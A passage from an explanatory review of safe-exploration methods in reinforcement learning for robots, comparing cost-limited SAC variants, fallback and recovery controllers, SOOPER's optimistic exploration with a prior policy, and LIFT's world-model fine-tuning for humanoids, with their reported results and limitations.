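Yang and colleagues used this measure in an earlier algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). One version approximates the distribution of costs with a bell curve, which Yang warns may underestimate the danger. In the second case above, this approximation gives a CVaR of 216 instead of 250. A second version estimates the shape of the distribution and behaves more cautiously. Limiting CVaR still doesn't rule out failures. If a fall ends the episode and counts as 1, a limit of 0.1 on the average cost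 of the worst tenth of episodes allows 10 falls in 1,000 episodes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead uses a safe fallback policy to keep every episode within its limit with high probability.

### When entropy and safety pull against each other

SAC with a cost limit has to meet both the limit and an entropy target. Recent algorithms such as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still combine entropy and cost in a single objective.

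Sometimes no policy can meet both the entropy target and the safety limit. Suppose a robot has one motor, and only a tenth of the range of commands is safe in every state. A policy that uses only safe commands has an entropy of at most −1.61, below SAC's usual target of −1. To reach the target, at least 11.5% of the policy's commands must be unsafe, more than twice the share of unsafe steps that PointGoal's limit allows. The temperature and the penalty for unsafe events then both keep rising. Yang expects that such methods may settle on a policy that violates a constraint when the constraints contradict each other. The conflict is milder if the robot spends much of its time in states where most commands are safe, because SAC's entropy target is an average over states.

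One way to reduce the conflict between the entropy bonus and the safety limit is to make the bonus negligible. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in one of its comparison methods, SAC with a cost limit, by fixing the temperature at 0.00001 for navigation tasks. An extra 10 units of entropy are then worth only 0.0001 units of reward. *Guardian* (2025) keeps the bonus but restricts the policy to permitted actions. This removes the direct conflict but requires a rule that identifies the permitted actions in every state.

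Kim, Heo and Oh, in *SafeTAC*, changed the measure of entropy instead. The best SAC policy gives every action some probability, and they point out that a needless action could put a robot in an irreversible state. Their algorithm uses *Tsallis entropy*, a family of measures with an adjustable index q. At q = 1 it is the ordinary entropy, and at q = 2 it is

1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²

For any q above 1, the best policy can give a bad action a probability of exactly zero. For example, suppose one action has Q = 1, another has Q = 0 and the entropy weight is 0.5. The best policy chooses the worse action 12% of the time with ordinary entropy and never with q = 2. SafeTAC does not fully achieve this in practice, because its policy is a mixture of bell curves, which give every command some probability.

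SafeTAC also uses CVaR and a trust region. The researchers trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and had the real robot drive to a series of goals among obstacles. They compared SafeTAC with WCSAC, CPO and TRC, a trust-region method with a CVaR limit but no entropy bonus. The first column of numbers shows violations during simulated training, with q = 1.2 for SafeTAC, and the other columns show results on the real robot.

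| Method | Violations in training | Return | Violations | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC | 223,000 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0 of 10 |
| TRC | 201,000 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 96,000 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 523,000 | 7.4 | 616.1 | 8 of 10 |

SafeTAC earned by far the highest return without a collision, but it had twice as many violations as TRC. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy bonus can make a policy slightly more dangerous. Raising q from 1 to 1.2 reduced violations during training from 385,000 to 223,000 for the Jackal, but made little difference for the other three simulated robots. The evidence that Tsallis entropy makes exploration safer is therefore limited. All the methods had tens or hundreds of thousands of violations in training, so none would have been suitable for learning from scratch on the real robot.

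### The frozen robot

A robot can satisfy almost any safety limit by standing still, and Kim and colleagues argue that a safety constraint can lead to this behaviour when the robot doesn't explore enough. On the real Jackal robot, WCSAC had no violations, but its return was less than a tenth of SafeTAC's. Kim and colleagues attribute WCSAC's excessive caution to a multiplier that rose too high.

Another test replaced SafeTAC's trust region with a multiplier. On a simulated navigation task, the score, which divides return by the number of violations plus one, fell from 10.1 to −0.15. The multiplier left the robot almost unable to do the task, yet the number of violations during training barely changed, at 118,000 compared with 119,000.

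Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, describe the same problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations can stop an agent from exploring risky states that lead to high reward. Their method learns how safe each state is and gives the policy this information, so that the agent can be cautious only where necessary. They report better task performance and fewer violations during training.

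Errors in the cost estimates can have the opposite effect. A policy that minimises estimated cost tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as an ordinary policy favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the estimates for one version of SAC fell to about −800, although the true cost had to lie between 0 and 100. The researchers solved this by preventing the estimates from falling below zero. Adding a fixed safety margin is less reliable. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), adding 5 to the estimated cost led to more violations than adding 3.

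### Carrying a safe explorer into a new task

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use a safe explorer once a robot has a task. The method, SaGui, first trains a *guide* to explore safely in a simulator or laboratory. A second policy, the *student*, then learns the task in a setting where safety violations matter. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it after the first unsafe event. The student earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would be likely to take. This bonus is proportional to the penalty for unsafe events, so it fades as the student becomes safe.

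In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, only SaGui and EGPO, of the methods compared, kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on the new task. EGPO used an expert that had already learned the task. Starting SAC or CPO from a policy that had practised exploring did not keep the cost within the limit, and sometimes made the results worse.

A guide that maximised only action entropy was safe but stayed in a small area. A guide rewarded for moving further at each step explored more widely, and its students needed less practice.

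Yang and Spaan later used CEM to train the guide for PointGoal and CarButton. Students of the CEM guide quickly earned high rewards while staying safe. Students of the cautious SAC explorer were very safe but earned less than agents that learned without a guide. Students of MEPOL learned quickly but were no safer than agents without a guide. MEPOL's policy was too dangerous to take over after an unsafe event, so the researchers disabled takeovers for its students. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of learning from a better explorer.

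SaGui counts as safe only if the guide's training violations are excluded and unsafe events have the same causes in the laboratory as in the new setting. The guide also takes over only after something unsafe has happened, which may limit the time a robot spends in a hazard but can't undo a fall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) instead uses state coverage to collect data that helps a later algorithm learn safely. An agent first practises reaching varied states without a task, which produces examples of both successful behaviour and constraint violations. These examples replace data from hand-designed controllers. Because the violations are useful data, the first stage has to take place where they do no harm.

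### Staying within the limit at the end of training

A multiplier can make the cost swing above and below the limit. If one round exceeds the limit by 10 and the next is 10 below it, the average looks fine, but an engineer who happened to stop after the first round would have an unsafe policy. Wolf and colleagues point out that the guarantees for a 2025 multiplier method by Ying and colleagues cover only such averages. Their own method, policy gradient penalty (PGP), instead maximises

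entropy − β ( excess cost )²

where the excess is zero if the policy is within the limit. The weight β stays fixed, so there is no price that can overshoot.

The experiments compared the two methods on a grid with hazards and on SafeCartpole, where a cart must swing up a pole without moving too far from the centre. They measured how often the policies from the last part of training met the safety limit, within a small tolerance.

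| Task and tolerance | PGP | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid, 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole, 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| SafeCartpole, 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |

PGP achieved this while still exploring. On SafeCartpole, 86% of its late policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% for the multiplier method. On the grid, its entropy was only slightly below that of an agent with no safety limit. The main drawback was slower learning. Raising β from 0.005 to 100 increased the training needed on the grid from 2,200 rounds to 10,000. However, once β was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further hardly affected the final entropy.

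Wolf and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, PGP's final policy comes close to the best possible entropy and nearly meets the limit. The number of episodes in their bound grows with the sixth power of the required accuracy, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. They expect the bound can be improved. They call CEM heuristic and say it has no convergence guarantee. Yang and Spaan derive an approximate guarantee for CEM, but it assumes that every policy update comes close to the best policy for the current safety penalty, which a neural network may not achieve.

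Wolf and colleagues did not test CEM itself, and all their experiments were in simulation. On SafeCartpole, PGP's policies moved closer to the edge of the permitted region as training went on, because using more of the track let them swing the pole up faster. On a real cart, this would leave little margin for error if the motor were worn or the track slippery.

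## Exploring with a safe controller to fall back on

A policy that learns under a cost limit usually has to cause some unsafe events before it can avoid them. A fallback controller is a second, cautious policy that takes over when the learning policy is likely to cause a failure. The learning policy can then keep trying varied commands while the fallback prevents most failures. How well this works depends on how early the robot switches and how reliable the fallback is.

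### Correcting one command at a time

The smallest intervention changes a single command. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put a *safety layer* between the policy and the motors, a short calculation that replaces a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. It works with a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a position, that must stay below a limit C. A neural network learns how strongly c responds to the command a in each state:

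c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

If the predicted value is above C, the layer subtracts just enough of g(s) from the command to bring it back to the limit:

safe command = a − λ g(s), with λ = max( 0, ( c(s) + g(s)·a − C ) / ( g(s)·g(s) ) )

Suppose a cart is at 0.85 m and must not pass 0.9 m. Each command sets its velocity for 0.1 seconds, so g = 0.1. A command of 1 m/s would take the cart to 0.95 m. The formula gives λ = 5, which lowers the command to 0.5 m/s, so the cart ends the step at 0.9 m.

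The researchers tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach targets without leaving a bounded area. They trained each policy ten times with DDPG and ran a test episode after every training episode. With the safety layer, no test episode ended in a violation, and the paper states that no violations occurred during training either. They also trained policies without the layer, using penalties for coming within various distances of the boundary, and every version still had many violations. Without the layer, the spaceship never learned its task, because each violation ended the episode before the spaceship could find the target.

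The count of zero violations excludes the data used to train the safety layer. For each task, the agent first took random actions for 1,000 episodes, and an episode ended early if it violated a constraint. Dalal and colleagues compare this to a data centre, where a backup controller takes over once the temperature reaches a conservative threshold. The backup protects the data centre's equipment, but a robot could be damaged if it collected its data by hitting walls.

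Holding one random action for a whole episode made the network's predictions more accurate than drawing a new action at every step, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. Smooth noise causes less wear on gears, but here it gave the layer a poorer estimate of how commands affect safety.

The method also assumes that a correction over one or a few steps can prevent a violation. This holds for the ball, whose velocity can change instantly. The spaceship has momentum, so the layer began correcting the ship's commands 0.05 units before the wall, in a corridor 1 unit wide. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so a margin of 0.05 m would be too small. A legged robot that has lost its balance may need several coordinated steps to recover, and a layer that adjusts one command at a time cannot plan them.

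### Training a separate recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy to make such longer recoveries. The first policy learns the task with SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2. The researchers did not want the recovery policy to explore widely, so they gave it no entropy bonus, which avoids random exploration when it is most dangerous.

A *safety critic* decides which policy acts. For each proposed action it estimates

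Q_risk(s,a) = E[ Σₖ γ_riskᵏ cₖ ]

where cₖ is 1 if the robot violates a constraint k steps from now and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first violation, so with γ_risk = 1 this would be the probability of ever failing. A lower γ_risk makes distant failures count for less. The recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In the main test on a physical robot, γ_risk was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.55⁵ = 0.0503, just above the threshold, but one six steps away has a risk of 0.028. Even with a perfect critic, the safe controller would therefore take over no more than five steps before a certain collision. Five steps may be enough for a slow arm, but not for a machine that takes longer to stop.

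The critic and the recovery policy first learn from examples of failure. For the physical robot, the researchers recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated a constraint, by placing the arm in random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. On a simulated task, the method performed much worse without this first stage, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. The robot still has to fail to learn to recognise failure, but its engineers can choose where this happens and supervise it.

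Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, including lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, and on a da Vinci surgical research robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. They scored each method by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. Their method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and three times as high on the real robot.

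A ratio like this is a poor measure of how much damage a robot would suffer. A method with 199 successes and 19 violations scores 10, the same as one with 9 successes and no violations, though the second is clearly better for a fragile robot.

In the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control when at least 95% of violations happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery came too late or failed. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was in control for 0% of violations. The critic did not detect the danger in any of them, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

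### Four falls on a legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* replaces the safety critic with a simple physical model. It criticizes Recovery RL for first training the critic on a policy that seeks out violations, because the critic may then misjudge a learner that behaves differently. A neural network can also be wrong about states that were not in its training data.

Google's researchers instead defined a *safety trigger set*, the states in which the robot is close to falling but the recovery policy can still prevent the fall. In these states, the body might be too low or tilted too far. When the robot enters the set, the recovery policy takes over. It returns control only if the physical model predicts that the learner will stay out of the set for a certain number of steps. Without this forecast, control could switch rapidly between the two policies. Each step under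 the recovery policy also reduces the learner's reward, so the learner comes to rely on that policy less.

The learner practised three skills on a real four-legged robot. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Google's own account of the experiment by a different Yang from the developer of CEM, gives these results:

| Skill | Falls during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
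| Walking with less energy | 0 | Energy efficiency improved by 34% |
| Walking with the feet close together | 0 | Left and right feet 40.9% closer |
| Balancing on two legs | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row, compared with one before |

The 34% comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, which reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes on the robot. In simulation, the method had 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with.

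This record is much better than the Minitaur's hundreds of interventions, but the two robots were learning different things. Google's policy chose features of the gait, such as step frequency and foot position, and a conventional controller worked out the motor forces. The robot could already walk and was learning to walk differently. For two-leg balance, the researchers had also trained the policy in simulation. They had adjusted the trigger set on the real robot while a random policy drove it.

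During training, the robot's need for its recovery policy fell from 20% to nearly 0% for energy-efficient walking, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for two-leg balance. Removing the policy after training would therefore probably have led to many more falls in the balance task.

### Learning from what another controller did

A takeover also makes the robot's experience harder to learn from. Suppose the learner proposes a lunge, but the recovery policy steps back instead and the robot stays upright. If the algorithm stores only the backward step, the learner gets no feedback on the lunge and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the result of the recovery, so the learner treats the recovery policy as part of its environment and learns that proposing a lunge leads to a step back. In a test without this relabelling, the method rarely completed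 its task.

Letting a recovery policy take over suits SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO assumes that the policy it is updating chose every action, so takeovers bias its updates towards the recovery policy's behaviour. The usual correction divides by the recovery policy's probability density for the chosen action, but a deterministic controller has no such density.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, solve this by leaving the recovery steps out of one part of the calculation. They define a safe region around a normal standing posture and let the recovery policy act everywhere outside it. The learner then improves by following

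gradient = E[ ( Σ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ), over steps inside the safe region ) × return ]

The gradient is used to change the policy's parameters in a way that raises the return. These parameters don't affect how the recovery controller chooses actions, so recovery steps add no terms to the gradient sum. The return still includes the rewards from those steps, so the learner is worse off if it often needs a slow recovery. This gives an unbiased gradient for the learner and the recovery controller working together. It does not directly optimise the learner on its own, and the researchers assume that the recovery controller stays active after training.

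They compared this method, SafeExplorer, with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls on the half-cheetah, 43 times fewer on the ant and 21 times fewer on a Unitree Go1, and its final reward was at least as high as PPO's. These figures assume a recovery controller is already available. The researchers don't claim the method is practical for learning on hardware, since they used as much data as is normal in simulation.

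Even with SafeExplorer, 8.7% of the ant's recoveries ended in a fall. If recoveries fail independently at that rate, a robot has a 10% chance of getting through 25 of them without falling. A fallback that works nine times out of ten can greatly reduce falls, but if the learner needs help often, it cannot protect a robot that a single fall would destroy.

### A person as the fallback

A person can also take over, as the safety driver did when Raffin and colleagues trained their radio-controlled car. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a safety critic could call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is too hard to learn, but they did not test this. In their experiments on a physical robot, the critic gave no warning before any of the violations, so a supervisor who waited for its signal would not have prevented any of them.

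A human supervisor may also react too slowly. If a person needs a quarter of a second to react, a robot that receives 60 commands a second will have received 15 more by then. A supervisor can stop a slow drift towards a wall, but a fall may need an automatic response.

Learning from a person's interventions is also harder than learning from those of a fixed controller. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, earlier methods either imitate the person or discard the data. Their own gradient requires that the set of states where takeovers happen not depend on the learner's parameters. A supervisor who steps in sooner after seeing the robot fall several times would violate this requirement.

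### Seeking information instead of entropy

A fallback controller makes random exploration safer but no more useful. A fair coin has the highest entropy a coin can have, 0.69 nats, yet someone who knows it is fair learns nothing about the coin by tossing it. If all biases are equally likely at first, the first toss also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but 0.19 of that is information about the bias. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, only about 0.005 nats of the next toss's entropy is information about the bias, and the rest is chance that more data cannot remove.

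*Epistemic uncertainty* is the uncertainty that more data can remove. A robot can estimate it by training several neural networks to predict the next state and measuring how much their predictions differ. If five networks predict a tilt of 2.9°, 3.0°, 3.0°, 3.0° and 3.1°, the standard deviation is 0.06°, and the robot would probably learn little from trying the command. If they predict 1°, 2°, 3°, 6° and 8°, the standard deviation is 2.6°, so at least some of the networks could improve a lot with more data.

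An algorithm can turn this disagreement, σ, into a reward. At a fixed temperature, SAC's entropy bonus pays as much for a random choice on the millionth attempt as on the first, while a bonus for disagreement fades as the networks learn. The two can also work together, for example by maximising

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) + κ σ(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

where κ is the weight on information. The entropy term keeps the actions varied, and the last term favours those whose results the networks cannot yet predict.

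On its own, an information bonus can be more dangerous than random noise, because it steers the robot towards whatever its model is least certain about. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is therefore optimistic about what the robot might gain from unfamiliar behaviour, but pessimistic about whether that behaviour is safe. The paper proves that, under assumptions about how regular the dynamics and constraints are, the algorithm stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. It also presents a practical version that can learn from camera images.

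*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which As also co-wrote, criticises ActSafe for exploring without regard to the task. The robot first learns how the world works and only later pursues reward, so at first it may perform badly and collect data that the task does not require.

### Optimistic exploration with a cautious fallback

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a *prior policy* that is safe but does the task poorly, and learns a world model made of several neural networks. The algorithm favours unfamiliar behaviour, where the networks disagree, but the same disagreement also makes it hand control to the prior policy sooner.

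Before each command, SOOPER estimates the cost that would follow if the robot carried out the command and the prior policy then took over:

Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( cost + λσ ) ]

The term λσ treats uncertainty as if it were an additional cost. The robot carries out the learner's command at step t only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s,a) < d

where d is the cost limit for the episode. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the command.

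Suppose the limit is 5, the robot has already used 2, and there is no discounting. If the prior policy would add an expected cost of 1 and the uncertainty penalty is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the learner may proceed. If the command is less familiar and the penalty is 2.5, the total is 5.5 and the prior policy takes over. Once the robot has more data from that area, the penalty shrinks and the learner may try the same command.

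The learner can therefore enter states that the prior policy would normally avoid, as long as the prior policy could continue from there at an acceptable cost. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's method, SOOPER does not require that the learner be able to return to where it started.

The learner trains in the world model, where an attempt ends whenever the rule would call the prior policy. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would go on to earn. This encourages behaviour that beats the prior policy without relying on it. Without these early endings, costs stayed high on two simulated tasks, because the learner got no signal that it was triggering the fallback.

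The information bonus also helps when there is a safety limit. The best route may cross a region where the model's predictions are still uncertain, so the switching rule forbids it at first. A learner that maximizes only reward might never gather the data that would show the route to be safe. The bonus encourages the learner to explore the edge of that region even when the reward there is low.

### What the guarantee covers

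SOOPER's main theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. It assumes that

- the dynamics, reward and cost vary smoothly, with known limits on how sharply they can change;
- random disturbances follow a bell curve;
- the model's errors never exceed a known multiple of its stated uncertainty;
- the prior policy meets the limit under every version of the dynamics that initial knowledge allows, and from every state has an expected cost no higher than that of the best safe policy.

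The smoothness assumption includes a bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers have no reliable way to obtain for a real robot. The last assumption is also demanding, because a policy that walks safely from a standing start may be unable to recover from a steep lean that only the learner would get into.

"High probability" here refers to the chance that the guarantee holds. Like other limits on average cost, the guarantee still allows a policy to crash in some episodes. The researchers leave setting limits on particular states, and learning in a single run without resets, to future work.

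The theorem also requires a very large penalty on uncertainty. For a robot with 16 state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error multiple of 2, the formula gives a λ of 9,900. If σ were the same at every step, it would have to be below 0.000025 for the penalty to fit within a limit of 25. A learned model's uncertainty is unlikely to be that low, so the robot would hardly ever leave its prior policy. In one experiment that compared several values of λ, lower values gave better performance. The tests therefore support the algorithm's design more than its guarantee.

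A second theorem bounds the total return the robot loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from the data. The average loss per episode approaches zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. If Γ grows faster than that, the bound grows faster than N and no longer guarantees any improvement.

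### Results in simulation and on a race car

The researchers trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued training with the correct physics. The tasks included walking, balancing a pole and driving among obstacles. The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy, and with two methods that have a cost limit but no fallback. They started all four methods from the same prior policy and repeated each experiment five times.

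SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task throughout training. On each task, its final return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. Most of these experiments report cost as an average over 128 attempts, so the results do not show how often individual attempts went wrong.

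In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car receiving 60 commands a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Across five separate runs, SOOPER kept the cost within the limit throughout training on the real car and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted for much less than a crash, and the car could hit a tyre and still stay within the limit. The test compared SOOPER only with its prior policy, so the evidence that it is better than other algorithms comes from simulation.

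### Where the safe policy comes from

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* argues that simulation or past data can often supply a safe starting policy, and that this policy does not have to do the task well. This responds to the objection that requiring such a policy assumes away the hardest part of the problem, because a robot whose controller already avoids failure has little left to learn about safety. The race car supports the paper's argument, since its simulator was good enough to produce a cautious driver and learning on the real car then doubled the reward.

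The simulator doesn't have to be exact, but its errors must be small enough that a cautious policy stays safe despite them. In the simulated tests, the researchers trained the prior policies under many slightly different versions of the physics and added a penalty wherever those versions predicted different outcomes. This makes a policy careful where the simulator is least reliable, but it doesn't protect against a danger that is missing from every version.

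Past data is a less complete answer. In a second test on the race car, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, instead of directly from a simulator. But a policy from the simulator had driven the car to collect those steps. Daneshmand and colleagues also point out that failures happen while a dataset is being collected. The same is true of the failure examples in Recovery RL and the random episodes that trained the safety layer.

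Sometimes a very simple fallback such as braking is enough for safety, although braking is safe only for a robot that can stop where it is. In a simulated navigation task with the goal halved in size, a robot that braked as its fallback stayed within its cost limit. It learned more slowly than with SOOPER's prior policy, which had already learned to reach the larger goal. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. A good prior policy can therefore speed up learning as well as prevent failures.

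## Keeping the randomness inside a learned model of the robot

SOOPER trained its learner in a *world model*, a learned predictor of the robot's next state, but the race car still had to carry out the learner's unfamiliar commands, with a cautious policy ready to take over. LIFT, by Huang and colleagues, is stricter and keeps random exploration off the robot altogether. It trains a humanoid's policy with SAC in simulation and then adapts it to a new environment. During adaptation, the robot always takes its policy's most likely action, and all random actions happen in a world model.

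Levy and colleagues had already kept the randomness inside a learned model when training their four-legged Go1 robot, but the robot learned from scratch, which Huang and colleagues consider unsafe for a humanoid. A humanoid with one foot in the air balances on a single sole, so a small random movement can tip it over.

### Training under many versions of the physics

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers usually vary the physics between simulated attempts, a technique called *domain randomisation*. For the Booster T1 humanoid, Huang and colleagues drew the floor's friction coefficient from between 0.2 and 0.6, changed the torso's mass by up to 1 kg and multiplied joint stiffness by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. They also pushed the simulated robot every 5 to 10 seconds. A policy that can walk under all these conditions is more likely to walk on a real robot, where the exact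 friction and stiffness are unknown.

The number of simulations also matters. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a Unitree Go1, one trained with 128 varied simulations running at once and the other with 8,192. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward.

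Varying the physics does not always close the gap to reality. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, point out that a fixed range of physical conditions may leave out a heavy load or a worn part, while a policy trained on a very wide range can become too cautious. Simulators also model some effects badly. In tests by As and colleagues, a Franka arm found a cube but often failed to grasp it, and a race car overshot its parking spot because the simulator modelled skidding inaccurately. Policies trained with PPO and with SAC both did much worse on the real robots than policies that had trained on those robots, so the choice of algorithm does not explain the gap.

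In LIFT's first stage, about 1,000 simulated T1 robots practise at once on a single graphics card, using the 12 motors in their legs. The policy uses only what the real robot can measure, but the critics also receive information such as the robot's true speed and which feet touch the ground. Ten hours of automatic tuning cut this stage from seven hours to half an hour. According to the project page by Huang and colleagues, a policy that had practised on rough simulated ground could then walk the real robot over grass, mud and slopes without further training.

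### Known physics with a learned correction

The second stage uses the recorded simulation data to train the world model. The model calculates the robot's acceleration from

M(q) q̈ = τ_motor + τ_ext − C(q, q̇) − G(q)

Here q is the position of the body and joints, q̇ is their velocity and q̈ is their acceleration. M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, G is the effect of gravity, and C covers forces that come from the motion itself, such as centrifugal force. Engineers can calculate all three from the robot's design, and the motor torques τ_motor follow from the commands. The remaining term, τ_ext, combines the effects of contact with the ground and energy losses such as friction. It is hard to calculate, so a neural network estimates it from the state and the action.

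The network also estimates the variance σ² of each prediction. Training minimises

error² / σ² + ln σ²

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The total is smallest when the variance equals the typical squared error, so if the typical error is 2, the best value is σ² = 4. Huang and colleagues write that this encourages a large variance in unfamiliar states. However, the loss is computed only on states in the training data, so it does not directly control the variance elsewhere. Disagreement between several networks, which SOOPER uses, is a more direct sign of missing data.

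Levy and colleagues used the same kind of model, but Huang and colleagues had to add the body's height to the state for humanoids. Without it, the model's predictions became unstable and fine-tuning failed.

### A cycle of fine-tuning

The third stage repeats four steps:

1. The robot walks for up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and takes the mean action of its policy every time.
2. The world model trains on the new data. It predicts four steps in a row, each from its previous prediction, so that training also reduces errors that build up.
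3. Starting from recorded states, the SAC policy acts randomly in the world model for up to 20 steps.
4. SAC updates the critics and the policy, mostly with data from the model, and the new policy goes to the robot.

For a bell-shaped policy, the mean action is also the most likely one. The paper's pseudocode shows a random draw in the first step, but the text states several times that the robot takes the mean action.

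Limiting predictions to 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, helps because errors grow as the model predicts further ahead. If an error of 0.1° in the robot's tilt doubled every five steps, it would be 1.6° after 20 steps and over 100° after 50. The critics estimate the reward that would follow the last step, so the policy can still learn about later consequences. Predictions are one step long in the first cycle and lengthen to 20 steps over the next ten cycles.

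An attempt in the model stops when the body's height, speed or tilt, or a joint's position or speed, passes a set limit. This prevents SAC from learning from long sequences of physically impossible states. The algorithm calculates rewards directly from the predicted state. Huang and colleagues did not use a second network to predict rewards because small errors in the state would add up and make its estimates unreliable.

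### Tests in a second simulator

Huang and colleagues first tested fine-tuning by moving policies from the MuJoCo simulator to Brax, which calculates contact with the ground differently. The policies had been trained at speeds of up to 1 m/s and were fine-tuned at target speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. In eight runs for each target speed, the T1 learned to walk stably at close to the target. It needed about 40,000 time steps in Brax, or 800 seconds of motion.

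The project page by Huang and colleagues describes examples for the T1 and for a Unitree G1 humanoid:

| Robot and target speed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| T1, 1.0 m/s | Nearly 0.9 m/s, drifting sideways | Nearly 1.0 m/s, much straighter |
| T1, 1.2 m/s | Unsteady first steps | Steadier first steps, higher speed |
| T1, 1.5 m/s | Unstable | Stable at 1.5 m/s |
| G1, 1.2 m/s | Nearly 1.0 m/s | Nearly 1.2 m/s |
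| G1, 1.5 m/s | About 1.0 m/s | Nearly 1.5 m/s |

Of the methods compared with LIFT, ordinary SAC quickly diverged. FastTD3, a version of TD3 for large-scale simulation, swung between better and worse results and then collapsed. PPO produced reasonable walking at first but slowly deteriorated until it collapsed too. Like LIFT, all three had to learn without exploration noise, but they had no world model to explore in. The comparison therefore shows that the model is valuable when the robot cannot act randomly, but not that LIFT would beat these algorithms if they could explore as usual.

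Huang and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to overfitting on noise-free data, but there may be another cause. As and colleagues saw standard SAC collapse similarly after a change in physics. The critic, still adapted to the old physics, overestimates the value of some actions, and these take the robot into states where the critic is even less accurate. As and colleagues made each policy update smaller and updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, so that the critic could adapt between policy updates. With these changes and some initial data from the unchanged policy, SAC's performance improved on all three of their real robots without a world model. Huang and colleagues did not compare LIFT with a version of SAC that had these changes.

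LIFT also depends on its first two stages. When the world model was not pretrained, the T1 still learned to reach 1.5 m/s, but more slowly. When the policy also started from scratch, it mostly learned to stand still.

### What noise-free data leaves out

A robot that never varies its actions can produce data that fits several different models. Suppose a robot's lean follows

next lean = 1.2 × lean + 0.4 × push

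and its policy always pushes back by exactly the amount of the lean. The next lean is then 0.8 times the present one. The formula

next lean = 1.0 × lean + 0.2 × push

gives the same result, so no amount of data from this policy can show which formula is right. The two differ as soon as the push changes. If the robot pushed back twice as hard, the first formula predicts that 0.4 of the lean would remain, and the second predicts 0.6. A little random noise in the pushes would have revealed the difference.

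LIFT has other ways to tell such models apart. The world model has already learned from random actions in simulation, and each cycle adds data from a slightly different policy. If the next policy pushed back by 1.5 times the lean, the formulas would predict different values, 0.6 and 0.7. Known physics also helps, because the robot's mass and geometry largely determine what a given motor torque does.

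Huang and colleagues tested how much the physics in their model mattered by replacing the model with an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same data. Fine-tuning failed, with returns close to zero. In the ensemble, the random policy often chose actions unlike those in the data. The networks then predicted impossible body heights, and the critics' errors grew out of control.

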